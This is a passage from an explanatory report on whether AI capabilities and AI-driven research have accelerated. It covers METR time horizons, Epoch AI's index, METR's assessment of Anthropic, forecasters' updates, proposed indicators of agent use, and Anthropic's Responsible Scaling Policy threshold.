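| Chance that the whole answer is right | 0.1% | 3% | 11% | 35% | 60% | 90% |

The top row improves steadily, while the bottom row seems to rise suddenly. On a test with 100 questions, the weakest model would probably score zero and look incapable.

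Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on arithmetic problems with OpenAI's GPT-3 family. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the same outputs showed smooth improvement. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more questions, even the small models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. The researchers also produced artificial "emergence" in image models by choosing a strict enough score.

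Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the paper by Schaeffer and colleagues had not fully dispelled the idea of emergence. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a model can't solve at all without a minimum number of layers, which is a real threshold under any scoring rule. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), smoother scoring removes some jumps but others persist. *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still described the suddenness of these abilities as contested. Schaeffer and colleagues very likely explained most of the early examples, but a sharp rise in a strict score can also reflect a real jump in ability.

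A jump that comes entirely from strict scoring can still matter in practice. A company can't use an agent that gets 90% of the steps in a payroll run right, but may adopt it quickly once it completes whole runs correctly. Use could then rise sharply even though the underlying skill improved at a constant pace. Such a jump is evidence that agents have become more useful, but it does little to show that research has sped up.

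Jaffe and Sherburn's results show that two reasonable measures can disagree even without all-or-nothing scoring. Final scores grew steadily, while the computing time needed to match the expert fell much faster after the break. This is probably because scores improve slowly late in a run, so a slightly better researcher can reach the expert's final score many hours sooner. The claim that AI research skill has accelerated is therefore true only when skill is measured by computing time.

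### Why early data cannot fix a ceiling

METR does not fit a logistic curve to time horizons to estimate where growth will level off, although exponential growth cannot last forever. It chose not to because it has seen no sign of slowing, and because small differences in early data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

This is because a logistic curve starts out almost identical to an exponential. At any moment it lies below the exponential it started on by a fraction equal to its current value divided by its ceiling, *y*/*K*. A quantity that stands at 10 today is 5% below the exponential if its ceiling is 200, and 0.5% below if its ceiling is 2,000. No one could see that difference among models that scatter by 40%. But by the time exponential growth from 10 would reach 1,000, the first curve would be at about 168 and the second at about 669.

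The gap grows to half a doubling, the size of the scatter in the tester's example, only when the quantity reaches about 29% of its ceiling. Before then, the ceiling in a fitted curve comes mostly from noise or the analyst's assumptions. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits separate curves for base models and for reasoning, and predicts a plateau where METR's exponential keeps rising. The paper acknowledges that its model assumes progress will level off unless there is another major breakthrough. The forecast therefore depends on that assumption, even if the curves fit past data well.

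## Whether the pace has changed since 2024

AI models have very probably improved faster since 2024 than before, at least on tasks that software can score. Anthropic's models seem to have improved faster still since October 2025, but outsiders can check much less of that evidence. Data on how people use agents show no clear change of pace, and most of those series are too short to reveal one.

### Time horizons on the old and new tasks

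METR published doubling times for three periods when it enlarged its task suite in January 2026 (confidence intervals in brackets):

| Models released | Old suite | Enlarged suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Growth is faster on both suites when the start date is later, so the new tasks can't fully explain the apparent acceleration. The long-run trend is 1.9 doublings a year. For models since 2023, the rate is 2.2 on the old suite and 2.8 on the enlarged one, so the change of suite accounts for over 60% of the apparent acceleration. For models since 2024, the rates are 3.4 and 4.1, and the change of suite accounts for only about a third.

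Between the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the time horizon doubled 5.7 times on METR's old task suite and 6.5 times on the enlarged one. About four fifths of that difference comes from METR's lower estimate for GPT-4 on the enlarged suite, and the rest comes from its higher estimate for Opus 4.5.

The intervals don't properly test for a break, because the long-run trend also includes the models released since 2023. METR gives no interval for the fastest trend, the one since 2024, and anyone who chose that start date after seeing the growth rate change on the chart would overstate the evidence. Still, the gap between 196 and 109 days is far larger than the shift of under 10% that ErnestScribbler found when allowing for uncertain task lengths.

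In April, the forecasters Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that two of them had cut their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months, one to 4 months and the other to 4.5. Their reasons included the enlarged suite and the fact that newly tested models had stayed on the fast trend.

The post *METR Time Horizons* put growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, but predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027. It argued that companies could increase spending on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks, very quickly only while it was a small part of their computing budget.

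That slowdown had not appeared by November 2026. Faisal reported a doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days) for METR's newest suite, which is still tenfold growth a year but no faster than the trend since 2024 on either earlier suite. Time horizons therefore suggest that the pace rose around 2024 and has stayed roughly constant since, although comparing different suites could hide a modest change.

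### The 2024 break in Epoch AI's index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, shows a larger acceleration. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, but warns that its data from before 2023 are highly uncertain. Applying the same method to METR's time horizons, Epoch AI found a 40% acceleration in October 2024.

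Both dates are close to September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. When Epoch AI divided models by type instead of by date, the best reasoning models improved by 14 points a year and non-reasoning models by 6. But the estimated break in the index comes five months before the first reasoning model, so either the date is slightly wrong or something else was already speeding up progress.

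Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses a stricter test. Researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each data series, checked how well each curve predicted the next six months, then added another observation and repeated this. A curve with many parameters can fit past data well by luck but is much less likely to predict new data well.

They found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures: the index, METR's time horizons on a logarithmic scale, and a combination of maths benchmarks. A separate straight line for reasoning models, which started higher and rose two to three times as fast, fit the data best. But several curves that keep getting steeper fit nearly as well, so the data don't show whether the pace changed once or is still increasing.

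Progress on the fourth measure, WeirdML, followed a single straight line. This benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools. Companies may have done little training for such conditions, or the break may exist but be hard to detect because the series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

The change of pace in 2024 is well supported for programming and maths, where software can check the answers. Its cause is harder to establish because reasoning, heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer all arrived within a few months of each other.

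### The case for slowing growth

In February 2026, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani) used METR's own data to reach the opposite conclusion. It fitted a logistic curve to 15 leading models and put the inflection point, which is halfway to the curve's ceiling, at 6 June 2025. The best models then had time horizons of around 100 minutes, so the curve would level off at three or four hours.

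This result depends heavily on how the errors are measured. METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the time horizon, while the logistic curve minimises squared errors in minutes. Suppose a curve predicts 120 minutes for a recent model that scored 100, and 9 minutes for an older one that scored 5. The squared errors are 400 and 16, so the recent model has 25 times as much influence, even though its prediction is off by only 20% and the older model's by 80%. A curve fitted this way depends mainly on the last few models and very little on the growth before them. The sample also leaves out Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 289 minutes on the same suite, already above the likely ceiling.

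The paper's main model is more plausible. It multiplies one logistic curve for the base model by another for reasoning, with inflection points in November 2024 and June 2026. Under this model, growth can look exponential for years because a new technology takes off just as the previous one levels off, but progress stops if no breakthrough follows reasoning.

The Ge model's projections diverge from METR's exponential only after about 3 July 2026, so later data can test them. On METR's seven-month trend, the one-hour horizon of early 2025 would have reached about five hours by then. After both inflection points, each part of the Ge model can at most double, so the horizon cannot exceed about 20 hours. GPT-6 Astra has since reached a horizon of about a working week. In February, even the lower end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6, 5.3 hours, was already above the projection for July.

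These comparisons use newer task suites, so they don't conclusively refute the model, but its plateau now looks unlikely. Epoch AI's April study is less useful as a reply to the model than it seems. Only two of its eight curves could have shown a slowdown, because five can only bend upwards and another is a single straight line. One of those two, a pair of lines, performed best and showed faster growth. Ge, Bastani and Bastani also called continued exponential growth plausible, and said they wanted to show how fragile such forecasts are.

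### METR's investigation of Anthropic

Public benchmarks can't show what companies have built but not released. METR therefore examined how quickly Anthropic was improving its models internally, and published the results on 5 November 2026 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working on the estimate from 12 August to 29 October. They held around 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly for data analysis. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

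METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index:

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2× (1.3× or 3× would not surprise it) |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
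| AECI, other reasonable analyses | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| With models from all developers | 1.4× |

The earlier period falls almost entirely after Epoch AI's 2024 break, so METR was comparing the new pace with one that was already fast. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum post, puts the recent AECI trend at 29 points a year. Dividing by 1.9 gives an earlier rate of about 15, the same as Epoch AI's estimate for the best models after April 2024. If the two indices are on similar scales, progress went from 8 points a year to 15 and then, at Anthropic, to 29.

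The 1.4× estimate makes this less certain. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Perhaps other developers haven't sped up as much. METR also notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, with the best models close to the maximum score.

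Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including forecasts, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR was allowed to disclose that these redactions happened and to list their subjects. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

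Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. One METR team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic during the period METR's disclosure covered, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

Another internal figure is similar. In an August report, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. METR calculated from the private version of the report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic thought its central estimate, just below two, was more likely too high than too low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*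 (2026) judged it plausible that the company had already crossed its early-warning threshold in July. Both estimates come from data Anthropic collected, so they don't independently confirm each other.

### What unreleased models add

Scores from unreleased models help to distinguish a one-time jump from a faster trend. Anthropic's public models alone are consistent with a single jump, which came with its larger Mythos models, and an otherwise unchanged pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that this explanation fails when internal models are included, because scores kept rising faster after the Mythos jump than before it. He adds that the newest internal models raise the estimated acceleration from about 1.7× to 1.9×.

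A jump may still explain part of the rise. In dprkay's reanalysis, a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the pre-Mythos rate also fits the data well. This matters for forecasts because a company may not find another jump of the same size next year. With so few models after Mythos, it is easier to rule out a jump with no change of pace than to measure the new pace.

Including unreleased internal models only at the recent end of a trend makes progress look faster, because a company finishes a model some time before releasing it. This distortion is probably small here. Two internal models score 1.6 to 1.7 points higher than public models with the same dates, which dprkay calculates is about three weeks of progress at the recent rate.

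The index could also miss improvements that matter inside a company. In August, Anthropic described an internal-use model that scored only 1.5 points above Mythos 5. But according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the model showed a big jump on a test of substituting for the company's researchers. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic hadn't trained it in many of the general skills that count toward the index.

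### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. By that estimate, if the pace rose by 90%, AI alone would have raised it by 0.8 × 90% = 72%, to about 1.7 times the old pace.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, didn't cause the acceleration in late 2025, but it thought other non-AI factors had probably influenced it. METR also found that models couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers described early signs that models soon might. Most of the reasons for the 80% figure are in the redacted evidence.

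Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that METR ruled out only training compute. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Tadepalli uses a model in which

**software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45**

If AI makes researchers *K* times more productive, a company has good reason to give them *K* times as much computing power for experiments. Progress then rises *K*-fold, with 55% of the rise (in logarithms) coming from labour and 45% from compute. On this basis, Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026) reduces AI's share of the total acceleration from 80% to 44%, attributes 36% to compute, and leaves 20% unexplained.

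This assumes that each extra unit of computing power costs the same. If the cost rises steeply because chips are scarce, the company buys less and AI's share of the credit rises. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share returns to 80% only if the cost of an extra unit rises about 2.5-fold with every doubling of computing power. But one Anthropic researcher told METR that the limits were now ideas and computing power rather than code, which suggests that computing power for experiments matters a great deal.

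The disagreement is partly about definitions. If Anthropic bought more compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI is still an indirect cause. However, forecasters need to separate the effect of AI from the effect of added compute, because companies can copy a better model at once but must wait for chips and electricity.

### Could the acceleration compound?

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling the overall pace requires researchers to be much more than twice as fast. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version. The argument starts from a definition:

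**effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × training compute**

Training compute and algorithmic progress are multiplied together, so their growth rates add. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of growth a year, for a total of two. If the total doubles to four while training compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, which is three times as much as before. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

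Labour is also only one input to algorithmic progress. If labour and experiments matter equally, and compute for experiments doesn't increase, progress is proportional to the square root of labour. Doubling progress then takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Cotra raises the figure for tripling to about ten because new ideas get harder to find, so researchers must work ever faster to keep the same pace. Ten times the labour here means one researcher doing ten days of work in a day, which is more useful than having ten researchers. Anthropic's staff informally report a multiple of about 12.

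Tadepalli's objection applies here too. If compute for experiments grew in step with labour, tripling algorithmic progress would take three times the labour instead of nine. Self-reports are weak evidence for choosing between these figures, since people may overestimate how much AI helps them. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, from which Kwa (2026) estimated that coding agents alone had at least doubled researchers' effective output. That estimate is consistent with either a threefold or a ninefold increase, and it assumes the newer code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with it.

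Acceleration would compound if better models made researchers faster, and those researchers then produced better models sooner. Cotra argues that naively extrapolating this loop leads to superintelligence within a year. The outcome depends on whether each improvement speeds up research more than the growing difficulty of finding new ideas slows it down. In Cotra's account, AI assistance already has to keep improving just to hold the pace at twice the old rate.

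In a July note on these feedback effects, METR (2026) said the effect of better models on algorithmic progress was the most uncertain link, and that it couldn't rule out a substantial acceleration. According to Lorica, METR's later work at Anthropic found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The benchmark data can't yet show compounding. METR fitted a single straight line to the scores since October 2025, and compounding would require the trend to curve upwards.

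### How forecasters responded

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts far more in response to METR's assessment than to the preceding months of data. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had reported only slightly shorter forecasts. The forecasters had also begun to rely less on time horizons, partly because nobody knows what horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers.

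Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had put the chance of this happening by then below 4%. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. The term means AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo previously had the earliest forecast, a 50% chance of arrival before 2029.

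They compared several methods:

| Method | Forecast for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending recent growth in the quality of AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of how much AI speeds them up | mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extending the research speed-up per index point | July or December 2027 |
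| Their full model, using only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The agreement among these methods is weaker evidence than it appears, because they rely heavily on data from one company. The February date comes from keeping only the runs that match an outcome that was very unlikely under the model. If METR's estimate is too high, this procedure selects the wrong runs. Lifland and colleagues looked into why their model had failed but reached no strong conclusions.

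Other forecasters disagreed about how surprising the assessment was. Mowshowitz made only minor changes, because six weeks earlier Anthropic had already reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, but noted that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The assumption that no one will deliberately slow down may also be wrong. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) links to a late November report that Anthropic was delaying the training of its next model because of concerns about safety and self-improvement.

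### Slower growth on real work

Naam's strongest objection to these forecasts is that, from June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's models could complete at 80% reliability inside the company grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. The staff's familiarity with their own projects may explain much of the gap in task length at any given time, but it would multiply every estimate by about the same factor and so would not change the growth rate.

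The growth figures cover only four months at one company, and staff probably give harder tasks to better models. Naam also considers the objection that Anthropic may be far ahead, which is difficult to check because Anthropic hasn't published comparable data.

The pace could easily differ between kinds of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimated that time horizons were about 20 times longer on easily checked software tasks than on METR's suite, and reported an earlier expectation of only about 4 times. The gap opened faster than expected, which suggests that progress has been faster on easily checked work than on other work. A likely reason, according to Newsroom America, is that companies can use reinforcement learning more easily when software can check success than when success is vague or takes years to confirm, as with choosing a research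 direction. METR's twofold estimate has the same limitation because it covers only well-specified tasks.

### No clear break in how people use agents

Capability could speed up while use grows at its old rate, or the reverse. The best published series on use give little sign of a break:

| Series | What it measures | Evidence of a change of pace |
|---|---|---|
| Salesforce agents working outside their main area | Orchestration | Near 1% for most of 2025, then up to 5.9% by April 2026 |
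| Longest Claude Code turns | Autonomy | Rose until January 2026, then slipped |
| Codex users making requests of eight hours or more | Autonomy, indirectly | From 2.1% to 25.6% in five months, with no earlier rate |
| Companies with agents, in Gartner's survey | Density, indirectly | Two surveys, so only one growth rate |
| Established GitHub projects with traces of agents | Density, indirectly | Doubling time of about 220 days, then about 200 |
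| Google's API tokens | Density, indirectly | Quarterly growth between 38% and about 60% |

The Salesforce series is the best candidate for a change in pace because it has monthly data from before the change, but four months of growth are too few to rule out a one-time jump. GitHub's agent-started pull requests rose sixfold between March and September 2026, but there is no comparable earlier rate to show whether that growth was faster than before.

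Google's series is short, but it can rule out a very large change. If the growth rate had doubled during the year, quarterly growth would have risen from about 40% to 96%. It stayed close to 40% in the last two quarters, although limited computing capacity may have held it down. OpenAI's API tokens had a similar doubling time between 2023 and 2025. The two series show no sign of the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic over the same period, but they don't cover Anthropic's customers.

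Revenue is a broader indicator of use, and its growth does seem to be accelerating. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimates that the leading AI companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But Todd notes that OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so combined growth speeds up as Anthropic's share increases, even if neither company grows any faster than before.

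By a rough calculation, the changing split of revenue between OpenAI and Anthropic accounts for over a third of the rise in total growth from 4.7-fold to 8-fold. Suppose OpenAI always grows 3.5-fold a year and Anthropic tenfold. For the total to grow 4.7-fold in 2025, Anthropic must have started the year with about 18% of the revenue, and it would have ended with about 39%. The same two rates then give total growth of about 6-fold in 2026. The rest of the rise could be a real acceleration or the result of annualising a few unusually good months.

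Heavier use of agents is also making some measurements harder. In August 2025, METR began a new experiment to measure how much AI speeds up programmers by comparing tasks done with and without it. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that more programmers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably made the measured benefit too small. METR also couldn't reliably measure how long each task took for programmers who ran several agents at once. Because an experiment like this becomes less reliable as participants use more agents, its results could show a steady pace even if the real pace had changed.

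## Indicators to watch and the data they need

Repeating the six measurements below every quarter, with the same definitions, would probably show whether changes in how people use agents are speeding up or slowing down. The set is a proposal, not an established standard. Companies already publish some of these measurements, but irregularly and with changing definitions.

| Indicator | If growth is steady | If the pace has changed | Likeliest false alarm | Who holds the data |
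|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn length: median and 99.9th percentile, by month of sign-up | Both keep their old growth rates | Both rise faster, among old and new users | Agents waiting for slow tests | Companies that sell agents |
| Interventions: human approvals, corrections and answers per agent-hour, on a fixed mix of tasks | Falls by a similar percentage each quarter | Falls faster, with no loss of quality | New default settings for approvals | Companies that sell agents, and researchers who run trials |
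| Agents per supervisor: average agents running, divided by the people responsible for them | Constant doubling time | Shorter doubling time, with people still checking the work | Counting subagents that one lead agent manages | Employers, and companies that sell agents |
| Automatic starts: share of tasks that an agent or a schedule starts | The odds grow at a constant rate | The odds grow faster | One job set to run every minute | Companies that sell agents |
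| Spread beyond software: agent-hours in each other field | Each field keeps its own rate | Several fields speed up at several providers | One very large customer | Model providers |
| Capability gap: share of real tasks agents can do alone, minus the share people let them do alone | Keeps its recent direction | Widens if only capability speeds up, narrows if use catches up | Test tasks that are easier than real ones | Employers and outside testers, each with half |

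Turn length needs both figures because the 99.9th percentile could speed up long before most people change their habits.

The share of automatic starts needs a different scale, because a share can't keep doubling. If automatic and human-started tasks each grow at a constant rate, the ratio between them (the odds) also grows at a constant rate. Suppose the odds double every quarter from a starting share of 10%:

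**10% → 18% → 31% → 47%**

Both kinds of task are growing steadily, but the gains of 8, 13 and 16 points look like an acceleration on an ordinary chart. Task counts are also easy to inflate. One job that checks a server every minute starts 1,440 tasks a day, the same number as 144 people starting ten each. Weighting tasks by agent-hours would remove most of that distortion.

Growth within each field is a better measure of agents' spread beyond software than the field's share of all agent work. No field except software engineering accounted for more than a few percent of the API tool calls that Anthropic studied. If agents' work in law doubled while their work in software tripled, law's share would fall.

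To measure the capability gap, a tester could take 100 real tasks from a company, count how many an agent completes acceptably by itself, and count how many the staff let it do by itself. Both counts are numbers of tasks, so one can be subtracted from the other, unlike a time horizon and a turn length. If the counts are 60 and 25, the gap is 35 points. But if the agent fails at 10 of the 25 tasks it does alone, the staff are withholding 45 tasks it could do and handing over 10 it can't. These two errors partly cancel in the net figure, so the tester should publish both. Hong has already done the testing part at Epoch AI, using its staff's own work.

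### Keeping the tasks fixed

People intervene less when agents need less help, but also when they give agents easier work. Some programmers told METR (2026) that they attempt different kinds of tasks when working with agents, choosing ones that suit AI's strengths.

In a May note on this problem, METR distinguished AI's benefit on the tasks people used to do, its benefit on the tasks they do now, and its effect on the value of their work. These can differ greatly. Suppose an analyst used to spend 4 hours of a 40-hour week making charts, and AI makes charts ten times faster but helps with nothing else. The old week's work now takes 36.4 hours instead of 40, a 1.1-fold speed-up. If the analyst then spends half the week on charts, the new week's work would have taken 220 hours without AI, a 5.5-fold speed-up. The gain in value is presumably between the two, since few employers need fifty times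 as many charts.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a way to hold the work constant. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave everyone eight hours of active working time to speed up the same model-training script. Participants with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

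Nobody in this pilot had to work without AI, so the design should avoid the refusals that undermined METR's earlier experiment with programmers. The pilot used only one task, so the 1.8 may not apply to other work. Repeating the test on a broader set of tasks whenever a new model comes out would produce a series that isn't distorted by changes in people's habits. The researchers could also log every intervention in the same sessions.

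The LessWrong post *we need to get serious about uplift studies* estimates that something similar would cost about $10,000 per model, for 50 tasks that take an engineer with AI an hour on average. Using three engineers per task would triple that, and experts in fields such as cybersecurity could cost ten times as much. Together, these would bring the total to about $300,000 per model, a small sum for an AI company but not for most university laboratories. Fixed tasks also become less useful as models master them or are trained on them, so the researchers would have to replace some each year and run the old and new sets side by side.

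Agent-hours can change even when the tasks don't. Suppose ten tasks take five agent-hours and need ten interventions, or two per hour. A model that works twice as fast finishes them in 2.5 agent-hours, so the same ten interventions become four per hour. Anyone who publishes the hourly rate should therefore also publish interventions per task.

### Why several indicators should move together

When Anthropic's Mythos model scored far above the trend in spring 2026, Todd argued that a single data point should barely change the estimated trend. Anthropic might just have been catching up with its rivals, or it might have spent unusually heavily on training. Mythos seemed to cost about five times as much as its predecessor, and a company can't keep raising spending that quickly. Under either explanation, growth would return to its old rate. But the single result was also consistent with two other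 explanations Todd considered, under which fast growth would continue: models had learned general skills for working as agents, or AI was making Anthropic's researchers much more productive.

A second quarter of data helps to distinguish a one-time jump from a lasting rise in the growth rate, because the jump can look larger in the first quarter. Suppose the number of agents a company runs has been growing 40% a quarter. If a new product doubles the number at once, growth is 180% in that quarter and 40% in the next. If growth instead speeds up so that each quarter matches two earlier quarters of compounded growth, it is 96% in both.

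Requiring several indicators to move also reduces false alarms. If each of the six independently has a one-in-ten chance of a false alarm in any quarter, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%, but the chance of three or more is only 1.6%. If a single event, such as a change in default settings, also sets off all six in one quarter out of twenty, the chance of three or more rises to about 6.5%. Because one company's change can affect all of its indicators, three indicators from three companies are better evidence than six from one.

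Agreement between indicators makes a real change easier to detect, too. In the earlier example of a tester with six models on each side of a break, the growth rates differed by only 1.6 standard errors after a year. If six independent series each showed a change that strong at the same date, the combined evidence would be

**1.6 × √6 ≈ 3.9 standard errors**

The combined figure would pass even the stricter threshold of about 3.5 for change-point tests that search for the date, but it would be only 2.1 if the series' errors had a correlation of 0.5 with each other. Two quarters of joint movement are a good reason to investigate, but not enough to confirm a new trend.

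### A threshold already in force

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages severe risks from its models, includes a threshold for automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways of meeting it. One is to have a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other depends on a change in the pace of Anthropic's own research.

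The other concerns the pace of improvement across models. Anthropic must "observe or expect" two years of baseline progress in a single year. Automated research must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

An earlier version of the policy referred to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic reworded this after readers pointed out that it could mean doubling either the progress of AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers. The current threshold is about capabilities, which is much more demanding. In the simple model that Cotra uses, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of researchers' labour. If algorithms and training compute contribute equally to overall progress, doubling researchers' productivity raises the pace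 to only

**(√2 + 1) / 2 ≈ 1.2 times the old one**

Zinner compares three versions of Anthropic's share prospectus and shows that the company's position changed within about two weeks. On 26 October 2026, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the announcement was about where the company's research is heading, not about a single model.

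Letting expectations count is reasonable because benchmark scores reflect research that a company finished months ago. If Anthropic waited for a clear trend, its precautions could come too late. But outsiders can't check the forecasts. Anthropic's filing doesn't specify which future models the company has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. Anthropic also redacted forecasts, among other evidence, from METR's assessment.

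According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to pursue the relevant goals in its public safety roadmap. Zinner lists the company's plans, which include recording critical AI development work and using AI to search the records for dangerous behaviour by staff or AI systems. Anthropic also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but does not commit to following them on its own.

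### What would make the rule testable

Well-informed people disagree about when Anthropic crossed the threshold. METR considered mid-July plausible, although Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned against it. Anthropic was unsure in August, when the private version of its risk report added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", as quoted by Brinsa. Cotra concluded in early November that the company had crossed the threshold.

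Choosing the method in advance would remove some of this disagreement. As Lorica points out, METR's estimates varied so widely with the analysis that someone who chose the analysis after seeing the results could reach either verdict.

The baseline matters as much. Under its policy, Anthropic compares the current pace with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. Nobody can observe the first, and the second depends on the dates chosen. If Epoch AI's index and Anthropic's version of it have similar scales, Anthropic's recent pace is about 3.6 times the rate before Epoch AI's 2024 break but only 1.9 times the rate after it. Anthropic said in August that it was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused its speed-up in 2025. If so, some of that faster progress may belong in the baseline, which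 would make a doubling harder to reach.

A rule that lets expectations count can still be testable if the company records them. Anthropic could write down a numerical forecast, for example an 80% chance that its index will gain at least 30 points in the next twelve months, and deposit it with an auditor. It could also publish a cryptographic hash, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the text, and release the forecast itself a year later, when it would be much less useful to competitors. It would take several years of forecasts to show whether the company's expectations were reliable.

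The requirement about AI's role is harder to tighten. "Plausible" and "substantial" are both low bars, and it would be difficult to show that a company had failed to meet them. The policy could require AI to account for at least half of the speed-up, but METR's estimate of 80% was highly uncertain, so a precise number might only look rigorous.

### If organisations set the pace

Faster research at AI companies need not bring equally fast change elsewhere. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that human and organisational change will determine how fast AI transforms society. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar case in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet.

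Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks, so a tenfold increase in promising compounds wouldn't bring a tenfold increase in approved drugs. They want researchers to investigate whether drug testing can be made faster, and criticise both people who expect superintelligence to remove such obstacles and people who want to keep existing institutions unchanged.

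They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on work that software can check and on open-ended work. In the first results from CRUX, their project for testing agents on long, messy tasks, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the research papers that leading agents wrote. Newsroom America reported that Kapoor was unsurprised by models' weakness on the open-ended tasks in METR's November update.

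Slow organisations and weak open-ended performance could both keep AI's effects small, but they would affect the capability gap differently. If organisations are the bottleneck, agents will do well when testers give them a company's real tasks, but staff will rarely let them work alone, so the gap will be large. If open-ended work is too hard for the models, they will fail those tests and the gap will be small.

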